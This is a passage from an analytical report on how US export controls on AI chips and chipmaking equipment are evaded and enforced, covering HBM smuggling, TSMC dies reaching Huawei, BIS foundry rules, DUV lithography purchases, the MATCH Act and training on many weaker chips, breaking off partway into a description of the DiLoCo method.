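By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that the trade through CoAsia and Faraday had ended, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. They credited this to their own exposure of the scheme and warned that other smuggling might continue. The two companies' revenue is a reasonable test for a large trade through them, but it would not reveal the same trade if it moved to other companies or split among many small ones.

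*The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, describes a similar scheme a year later. Smugglers combine Samsung and SK Hynix memory from South Korea with cheap server processors and ship them through Hong Kong to Shenzhen, where workers separate the memory. Some of it may be damaged, but the price makes the risk worthwhile. If the memory and processor did not share a package, the exemption would not apply and the shipments would be plain smuggling.

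A Shenzhen broker said that a stack of HBM3E, a newer type, had cost a few hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost up to $4,000. An AI chip needs six to eight stacks, so at that price its memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000. A trader who bought stacks abroad for $2,000 each and sold them for $4,000 would break even if half of them were ruined. The control probably explains some of the price increase, since a shortage raises *V*, the value of getting around the control. But memory prices were also rising worldwide, and we can't tell from one broker's quote how much each cause contributed.

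According to the same summary, Huawei told some customers that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would rely heavily on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and suggested they find it themselves. There is no evidence that either manufacturer supplies Huawei directly, and SK Hynix says it stopped supplying Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia chips and surplus stock from cancelled projects. South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, a category that includes chips but is much broader than HBM, so the figure does not measure the memory trade.

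The evidence for removable memory therefore consists mainly of reporting by one analyst firm and one news organisation, with support from Faraday's revenue. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix in Ascend 910Cs. Teardowns like this can show who made the memory but not how it was obtained, because a stack bought legally in 2024 looks the same as one removed from a cheap package in 2025.

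### TSMC's dies and Huawei

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US restrictions took full effect. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

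Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, and that these wafers yielded 2.9 million dies. By their estimate, that was enough for 800,000 of the 910B, which uses one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which uses two. At four stacks of memory per die, those chips would need 11.6 million stacks, close to the 13 million that China had acquired. Huawei needed both stockpiles because neither part was much use to it without the other.

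The dies were also cheap, at about $170 each on these figures. If the memory cost $143 a stack, the two dies and eight stacks in a 910C cost about $1,500, not counting packaging or the chips that failed during it. Here *V* was large from the start.

Teardowns provide strong evidence of where the dies came from. Patel and colleagues write that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies in every one. But a few samples cannot establish how many dies there were. Other estimates are similar. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that nearly three million had been made, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government sources for a figure above two million. These estimates may share some sources.

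Estimates of the number of finished chips vary much more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues put the year's output at 805,000 and called Kessler's figure far too low. Kessler did not publish a breakdown, so he may have counted only what Chinese factories could produce.

In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US suppliers generally cannot sell to without a licence. BIS said that Sophgo and others were helping China develop advanced chips, but it published no account of how the dies reached Huawei. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US was fining TSMC $1 billion, but Reuters had reported only that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

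### Misrepresentation and lawful avoidance

If the reports are right, the die trade broke the rules rather than staying below the threshold. TSMC needed a licence to make chips for Huawei regardless of their performance, so someone had to conceal the real customer. The seller of a lawful gun kit, by contrast, can describe the sale accurately.

The dies were probably above the performance limit too. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's 384-chip system performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 781 trillion for each 910C. That gives the 910C a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, and each of its two dies about 6,250. Both exceed the October 2023 limit of 4,800, so an accurate description of the die would have stopped the sale even if the buyer had not been Huawei.

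The memory case depended much less on false information. Everyone involved could have accurately reported the performance of the cheap processor, and the package would still have fallen below the limit for processors. They might instead have misrepresented the package's purpose, which is much harder to measure than performance.

### What a foundry can know about a die

A foundry may not know the legal status of a die it makes, because that status depends partly on later testing and packaging. For example, the chip's designer can set the clock speed during testing, after the foundry has finished its work. Suppose a die has 160,000 circuits, each of which completes one 16-bit multiply-and-add step per clock tick. At a billion ticks per second, it performs 160 trillion steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 160 × 16 = 5,120. At 900 million ticks per second, its TPP is 4,608, which is below the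 4,800 threshold. The slower version may still need a licence if it is for a data centre and its silicon area is small, so the foundry also needs to know the intended market.

If the customer sends the dies to an outside packaging company, the foundry may not know whether each one will be sold alone or paired with another. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that contracts can bar a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that working out a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway.

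In October 2023, BIS listed warning signs. One was an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, which a foundry should treat as likely to need a licence. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. Foundries had no guidance on an order for a chip with 49 billion transistors, so a dishonest customer could avoid the warning sign by staying just under the threshold. BIS gave the example of a customer who orders a die just below 50 billion transistors and has a packaging company build it into a controlled product. It did not identify anyone who had done this, but it wrote that the broader risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical".

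### The January 2025 foundry rule

BIS responded with the presumption of control described earlier, which foundries and packaging companies have had to apply since 31 January 2025. It covers logic chips of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later, which includes the processors in most recent phones and laptops. A company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

| Who vouches for the chip | Condition |
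|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved or authorised | No transistor limit |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau, China and other arms-embargoed countries | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package |
| A packaging company that BIS has approved | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package |

For packages without HBM, the limit in the last two rows rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS kept the lower limit for packages with HBM because that combination is typical of AI chips.

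Approved designers are companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Designers based in Taiwan or in countries that the US considers reliable on export controls can temporarily hold authorised status instead, provided that they have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The foundry must ask authorised designers about matters such as ownership and report their orders to BIS every quarter. These designers were due to lose automatic authorisation in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, they can keep the status for only 180 days after applying for approval.

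The transistor count is an estimate that the foundry can make without studying the design:

Approximate transistor count = *D* × *A*

*D* is the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre, and *A* is the die's area in square millimetres. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a package reaches 30 billion with about 330 square millimetres of silicon. Splitting a processor into two 20-billion-transistor dies does not keep it below 30 billion, because the count adds up all the dies in the package, for a total of 40 billion.

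### The November 2026 revision

The rule still let an unapproved Chinese designer order chips if the foundry or an approved packager vouched for a low transistor count. According to National Law Review, BIS removed both options in November 2026 for any designer that is based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China or many other countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now generally have to be approved or authorised. A second new provision requires a licence for any controlled data-centre chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chip is going.

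National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop Chinese companies from having their own AI chips made abroad. The change alone would not stop a front company in a trusted country. To catch front companies, BIS relies on vetting and on the foundry's questions about ownership, and Patel and colleagues already considered such checks inadequate in 2025. They believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have other chips made at TSMC, including data-centre processors and networking chips, though they offered less evidence for this than for the Ascend dies.

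Companies have had little time to measure the cost of the revision. Holland & Knight expect a significant compliance burden throughout the chip industry and immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot qualify as authorised and already need approval. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

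### Industry objections to the original rule

Chip companies had already objected to the January 2025 version, mainly because it covers so many harmless products. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are unlikely to be useful for training AI. It also sought an exemption for prototype wafers whose cost several customers share. A design on such a wafer may yield only a few hundred dies, but each order still requires the full paperwork. Alternatively, the association suggested a ceiling of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer.

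The association also objected to the timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packager's statement before it can ship the dies. At that point the packager has not received the dies and can describe only the package it plans to make, so the association argued that the packager cannot make an accurate statement about the final product. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement when the foundry is shipping to an approved packager, which could still check the chip later.

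The association also wanted BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only make manufacturing more even. Excluding them would make the count more accurate but harder to check. A foundry can measure a die's area without trusting its customer, but it would have to look more closely at the design to separate working transistors from dummies.

BIS expected the 2026 extension to add only 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. That estimate leaves out delayed products and orders lost to competitors, which concern the association more. The association does not put a dollar figure on either in its comments.

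### A presumption compared with a numerical limit

A numerical limit works well when whoever applies it can measure the product. BIS can look up the H20's speed and die area. A foundry often cannot do the same for a customer's unfinished chip, and under the 2023 guidance that uncertainty favoured the customer. Under a presumption, missing information counts against the sale, which gives the foundry a reason to ask for it and the designer to provide it.

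Most unapproved designers have still had to stay below 30 billion transistors to remove the presumption. This limit is harder to exploit than the 50 billion in the earlier warning, because it applies to the whole package and a company other than the designer must confirm the count. But transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion. A chip that used its transistors equally well would reach a TPP of 4,800 with about 24 billion. A smaller chip would probably be less efficient, because it still needs circuits for memory and communication, but the 30 billion limit does not leave a large margin. Passing the transistor test only removes the presumption, so a chip that exceeds the performance limit still needs a licence.

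A presumption also catches more lawful trade. ATF applies its "readily" test to particular gun products, while the BIS presumption covers millions of ordinary chips until someone vouches for them. The presumption is workable because the industry has few advanced foundries and large designers, most of which BIS could approve in advance. The burden is heavier for small and new designers, who have no record for BIS to examine.

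The foundry rule does little to control removable memory. The logic die in the Faraday packages was made on a 16-nanometre process, so the presumption would apply to it, but a small die of that generation has only a few billion transistors. An approved packager could truthfully report a total far below 30 billion, even with HBM beside the die. SPIL's parent company, ASE, was on the first list of approved packagers. To stop this trade through a presumption, BIS would have to apply one to the memory itself, for example by treating HBM in any package as controlled unless the processor could make real use of it.

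## Older chipmaking machines and spare parts: trade records

Huawei cannot count on getting more dies from TSMC, so its future AI chips depend on Chinese foundries, especially SMIC, the largest. SMIC in turn depends on imported machines. Equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former US official who worked on these controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan withhold the best machines from China, but Chinese companies can still buy older ones, along with many parts and repairs.

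### Why lithography is a chokepoint

SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* gives the formula for the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print with one exposure to light:

Smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor *k* depends on the manufacturing process and cannot go below 0.25. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and usually has an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nanometres.

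Only ASML sells EUV machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, at the request of the United States. The ban is unusually easy to enforce because there is one seller and few buyers, and each machine fills three cargo jets. The machine is also very hard to copy. It has more than 100,000 parts and makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, but CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) notes that it is not expected to be commercially viable before 2030. Unlike gun receivers, which became easy to make at home, EUV machines that a factory can use have so far come only from ASML.

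### Near-advanced chips from older machines

A chipmaker can get past the 36-nanometre limit by patterning the same layer several times. In one method, the machine prints a set of lines, and the factory then grows thin walls along both sides of each line and removes the original line. Doing this twice produces four lines for each one printed. An immersion machine can print lines about 71 nanometres apart, measured from one line to the next, so in theory this method can reduce the spacing to 18. TSMC's 5-nanometre process needs a spacing of 28, as the names of chip generations no longer match any measurement on the chip. Both TSMC and SMIC have made 7-nanometre chips this way, without EUV.

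The buyer of an older machine therefore makes up for its weakness by using it more often, which takes more time and wastes silicon. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It cites reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips work. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield from older machines at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC does not publish its yields, so these are informed guesses. If the insiders are right, each working chip needs twice as much silicon and machine time, which would ruin an ordinary foundry but may be acceptable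 to one whose government wants the chips at almost any price.

### Purchases of permitted machines

The Dutch rules of 2023 restricted the better immersion machines throughout China. Their threshold is overlay, the error in aligning one exposure with another, which matters a great deal when a factory patterns a layer repeatedly. The strictest limit was 1.50 nanometres. ASML rated its NXT:1980i at about 1.6, so that machine needed a licence only for certain advanced factories, although it too can make 7-nanometre chips. ASML did not design the machine to escape the rule, since it launched it in 2015.

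Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. These figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 congressional study and the most detailed public account of the trade. Over 11 months the committee collected sales data from the five largest equipment makers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold rose quickly:

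| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older "dry" machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

McGuire puts the 2024 immersion purchases at 90 machines, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. China spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee's data can include foreign-owned factories in China, but state-owned Chinese companies accounted for 69% of the 2024 revenue.

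The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. That estimate probably covers only immersion machines, because by the committee's figures ASML sold China roughly 245 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. The buying has since slowed. Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that China provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. Some buyers may already have enough, since IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

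Fedasiuk and Torres estimated that the 90 machines from 2024 could pattern "several million" wafers a year. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year running nonstop. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the factory must do about a dozen of them two to four times each, so each wafer needs roughly 90 to 120 exposures. If the 90 machines did all of this work, they could pattern about two million wafers a year. The higher estimate is plausible if other machines handle the coarser layers.

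Huawei reportedly wants 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and only a fifth of them work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, about 5% of what the 90 machines could pattern. Actual capacity is lower because machines stop for repairs and most of China's are used for memory and ordinary chips, but 5% leaves a wide margin. China probably already has enough lithography machines for Huawei's near-term plans, and yield, memory and other equipment are more likely to limit its output. A ban on new machines would therefore do more to limit growth in later years than to reduce output now.

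### Restricted buyers and their substitutes

Much of American policy depends on who buys a machine, so the same etching tool may need a licence for one Chinese factory but not for another. Sales by the three American companies to buyers already under US restrictions fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron, which mostly did not need American licences, each more than tripled their sales to these buyers, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. The committee did not investigate whether any company broke the law, and it accused none of doing so.

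Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million. Its sales to other Chinese companies that the US restricted later, many of them in December 2024, rose by about $2 billion. The committee believes the companies restricted later were standing in for those already restricted. The sales fit that explanation, but new factories buying their first equipment would produce a similar pattern.

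### What customs codes leave out

Customs records cover more suppliers than the committee did but contain less about buyers. China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, up 4% from the year before, according to *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* by Silverado, a Washington think tank. Silverado puts the American share at 9%, or about $4.6 billion. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* cites a Nikkei analysis of Chinese customs data that found only about $2 billion in direct imports from the United States. The two counts probably include different customs codes.

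Both greatly understate American companies' role. The three big American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. They make many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, and customs officers record the place a machine was shipped from. Imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion in 2025, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The toolmakers' revenue also includes services, which don't pass through customs.

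*China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* notes that the trade codes include some machines for making solar panels and omit some for making chips. The codes also don't distinguish a machine that will produce 28-nanometre chips for cars from an identical one that will produce AI processors. Analysts can sometimes trace imports to a region, and TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) finds them increasingly concentrated in places such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. But Shanghai has both ordinary factories and SMIC's most advanced one, and a company can move a machine after it arrives.

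Parts are even harder to count. The Harmonized System has a subheading for parts of chipmaking machines, but many components, such as pumps and valves, fall under their own headings. A vacuum pump for an etching machine may appear in the same line as one for a food factory. Even within the parts subheading, a spare for an old ASML machine can't be distinguished from a component for a new Chinese one. There appears to be no published total for the components that Chinese toolmakers import, although the argument over parts controls depends heavily on it.

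### Parts, upgrades and repairs

Equipment makers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A rival in China can buy from many of the same suppliers. McGuire compares the rules that applied to American companies in late 2025 with those of the allies:

| Sale to China | US companies | Dutch and Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|
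| Tools needed specifically for advanced chips | Restricted everywhere | Restricted everywhere, except some DUV machines |
| Other tools for advanced factories | Restricted | Only some restricted |
| Repairs at advanced factories | Restricted | Largely allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Restricted for most | Allowed, unless designed for a restricted tool |

The United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of major subsystems, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing versions, so a Chinese company that loses its American supplier can often switch to a Japanese one. Ball, a former White House adviser, testified in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that even some components of EUV machines remain legal to sell to China.

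Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China could respond to a ban on whole machines by importing parts. They would still control whole machines first, because assembling a lithography machine from parts is much harder than buying one. The finishing cost, *F*, is far higher than for a gun kit. *F* also varies between parts. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has told investors that it could not operate without them. A government could control such optics almost as easily as it controls EUV machines, but pumps and valves would be much harder to control.

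An owner can also improve a machine it already has. Chinese factories are fitting older ASML machines with better wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems obtained through secondary channels, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. The stage moves the wafer and the sensors track its position, so better ones can reduce the overlay error that kept the machine below the Dutch threshold. A machine can therefore be legal when ASML ships it and perform like a restricted one a few years later. The reporting does not establish how many machines factories have upgraded. In December 2024 the US also restricted software that adapts DUV machines for repeated patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own.

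Repairs matter because lithography machines need constant attention. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months, and it argues that ending this service would significantly degrade China's machines within a year. IO+ estimates that yields would suffer after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* is more doubtful, because most of the engineers who service these machines in China are local hires or subcontractors who could keep doing the work for someone else. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and they come mainly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and from Gigaphoton of Japan, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, may be able to supply some.

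American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese factories after the October 2022 rules, yet SMIC's most advanced factory kept running and increased its output. McGuire attributes this partly to the Dutch and Japanese companies that stayed. This suggests that factories can keep operating when some suppliers leave, but it is weak evidence about lithography, where they have no comparable alternative supplier.

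### The MATCH Act

The main American proposal to close these gaps is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also create a presumption of denial for licences to supply equipment, spare parts or technical support to any factory of five named companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei), according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign machines that rely on American technology.

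The select committee went further and recommended restricting every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, which all advanced factories use, because a company can hardly design around the size of a wafer. It also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to list the important components and update the list every year. In early 2026 a bipartisan group of House members again asked for country-wide controls on both tools and subcomponents, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). The MATCH Act's provisions on parts, as described in April, mainly concern machines already in chip factories and would do less about parts that Chinese toolmakers put into new machines.

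By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports a late concession that would let foreign companies service restricted machines with American permission, instead of banning them from doing so. The effect of this concession depends on how readily officials grant permission. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

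The Dutch government opposes the act and prefers to decide licences case by case. Its foreign minister said in November that it aimed to stop Congress from passing the act, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Dutch have tightened their own rules before. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the act by Amuse on X, notes that they took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the United States in September 2024.

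Japan's government does not appear to have taken a public position on the act. It restricts a range of advanced tools but still lets its companies service Chinese factories and sell parts to Chinese toolmakers. Japan has much to lose, since Tokyo Electron earned more than 40% of its fiscal 2025 revenue from Chinese customers.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, or about €4.7 billion based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's service revenue in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure must include lost machine sales. Toolmakers also say that Chinese sales fund the research that keeps them ahead. In response, the select committee cites Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive,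 who said that if China could not expand, chipmakers would build the factories elsewhere. That may well be true for new machines over several years, but customers elsewhere will not pay to service the machines in China.

The more serious objection is that controls create competitors. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* concludes that American controls led to rampant stockpiling and sped up China's efforts to replace foreign technology. Chinese toolmakers had about 6% of their home market in 2020 and 14% in 2023. The broker Bernstein puts their share at over a quarter in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that localisation has passed 30%. The definitions differ, but Chinese toolmakers' share is clearly rising.

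China wanted to make its own chipmaking machines well before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets from a 2015 plan, including Chinese-made immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The controls probably still helped Chinese toolmakers, because a factory that fears losing its foreign supplier has a reason to try an inferior local machine, and the local company learns from the factory's complaints. The committee argues, however, that narrow controls let China replace one type of tool at a time, while broad ones would force it to replace everything at once, with a shrinking market of Chinese factories in which to try out new tools.

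China's progress in building its own chipmaking machines has varied more with how hard each machine is to build than with how strictly it is controlled. Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk. In lithography, where the controls are oldest and strictest, China missed its 2025 target. SMIC has been testing a DUV machine from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng. TrendForce describes the machine as a 28-nanometre tool that can make 7-nanometre-class chips through repeated patterning. McGuire estimated in 2025 that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

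## Many weaker chips in place of controlled ones: engineering measurements and training experiments

A company that cannot buy the best AI chips can buy a larger number of weaker ones, either Chinese-made chips or Nvidia products that are permitted. If the extra chips, electricity and engineering cost little, a limit on individual chips does little to restrain a buyer who can afford thousands of weaker ones.

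### How many chips a buyer needs

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the model and its training data among many chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how the chips analyse a batch of text, adjust the model's weights slightly and share the adjustment with one another, often several times a second. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, this routine assumes very fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that seldom fails. Using many weak chips makes the first and last of these conditions harder to meet.

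Dividing the same work among more chips leaves each chip with less arithmetic to do between data exchanges, so it spends more of its time waiting. This eventually limits the size of training runs even on the best chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts that limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations per run, and it would probably be lower for weaker chips.

Engineers describe these losses as utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The number of weak chips that can replace a group of strong ones is then

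*N* = *S* × (*T* ÷ *t*) × (*U* ÷ *u*)

Here *S* is the number of strong chips, *T* and *t* are the total processing performance (TPP) of a strong and a weak chip, and *U* and *u* are their utilisation.

Suppose a company wants to replace 1,000 H100s with L20s, the Nvidia chip whose performance density fell just under the 2023 limit. The H100's TPP is 8.3 times the L20's. The L20's links are a fourteenth as fast, so assume the L20 reaches 25% utilisation where the H100 reaches 40%, a ratio of 1.6. The company then needs 1,000 × 8.3 × 1.6, or about 13,200 L20s. At 275 watts each, they draw 3.6 megawatts, compared with 0.7 megawatts for the H100s.

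The H20 does better because it kept the H100's fast links. If it matches the H100's utilisation, about 6,700 H20s are enough, drawing 2.7 megawatts. The H20's TPP is only 24% higher than the L20's, but in this example the company needs half as many H20s as L20s. BIS dropped its limit on link speed in October 2023.

Clusters with more chips also have more frequent failures. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The same work would take about 217,000 L20s, and at the same failure rate per chip, the run would be interrupted every 14 minutes. If each interruption stopped training for ten minutes, Meta would have lost about 5% of its time with H100s and more than 70% with L20s. Developers can avoid most of that loss with software that lets the other machines continue when one fails, but someone has to write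 it and make it work on an unfamiliar chip.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has tried this approach on a commercial scale. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine, and it competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which does the same with 72 chips. The 910C is above the US performance limit, and most of its dies came from TSMC, so the system is weak evidence of what permitted chips can do. It does show that engineers can build a competing system from chips a third as fast as its rival's.

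The table gives Patel and colleagues' estimates from April 2025. The computing and bandwidth figures are peak speeds from the chips' designs, and the power figures are estimated rather than measured.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit computing (thousand trillion operations a second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
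| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 600 | 4.1 |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Nvidia fits its system into one rack, where copper cables can connect the chips. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, four of them just for switches, and over those distances it needs optical links with 6,912 transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, drawbacks that Huawei had more reason to accept.

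The extra electricity is a small cost. A company would need 60% of a CloudMatrix to match one NVL72, and that portion draws about 215 kilowatts more than the NVL72. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $150,000 a year, or 5% of the $3 million that Epoch AI assumes for the Nvidia rack. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of power anyway, because since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has.

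China has far less silicon to spare. The same 60% of a CloudMatrix contains about 460 large processor dies, while an NVL72 has 144. Huawei therefore needs more than three times as many good dies for the same peak computing, and Chinese foundries have trouble making them.

Peak figures don't measure how much useful work the chips do. Huawei's engineers reported in May 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI assumes the same 30% when it plans very large clusters of Nvidia chips. If Huawei's figure is right, slow communication between chips did not severely reduce its cluster's performance. But the company was measuring its own product, and the figure does not include the months its engineers spent on software. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 newer Ascend chips due in the last quarter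 of 2026.

### Joining distant data centres

A buyer may be unable to put all its chips in one place, perhaps because no site has enough power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two ways of training across several sites, one in which large companies connect their own data centres and another in which communities of strangers pool computers over the internet.

For a large company, spreading training across distant sites adds little cost. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a plan for 23 sites in the eastern United States, which would use 10 gigawatts in total and be connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Each site would process its part of a batch in about five seconds, then exchange updates with the others in about 0.22 seconds. At worst, these exchanges would add five days to a 100-day training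 run. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Nobody has built such a network. In the nearest test that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power, because a long network has more places to fail and needs permits from many authorities.

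Training over ordinary internet connections is much harder. A typical home can upload about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged full updates after every batch.

### The DiLoCo method

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that computers can exchange updates far less often. Their method has four steps:

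1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model's weights, *θ*.
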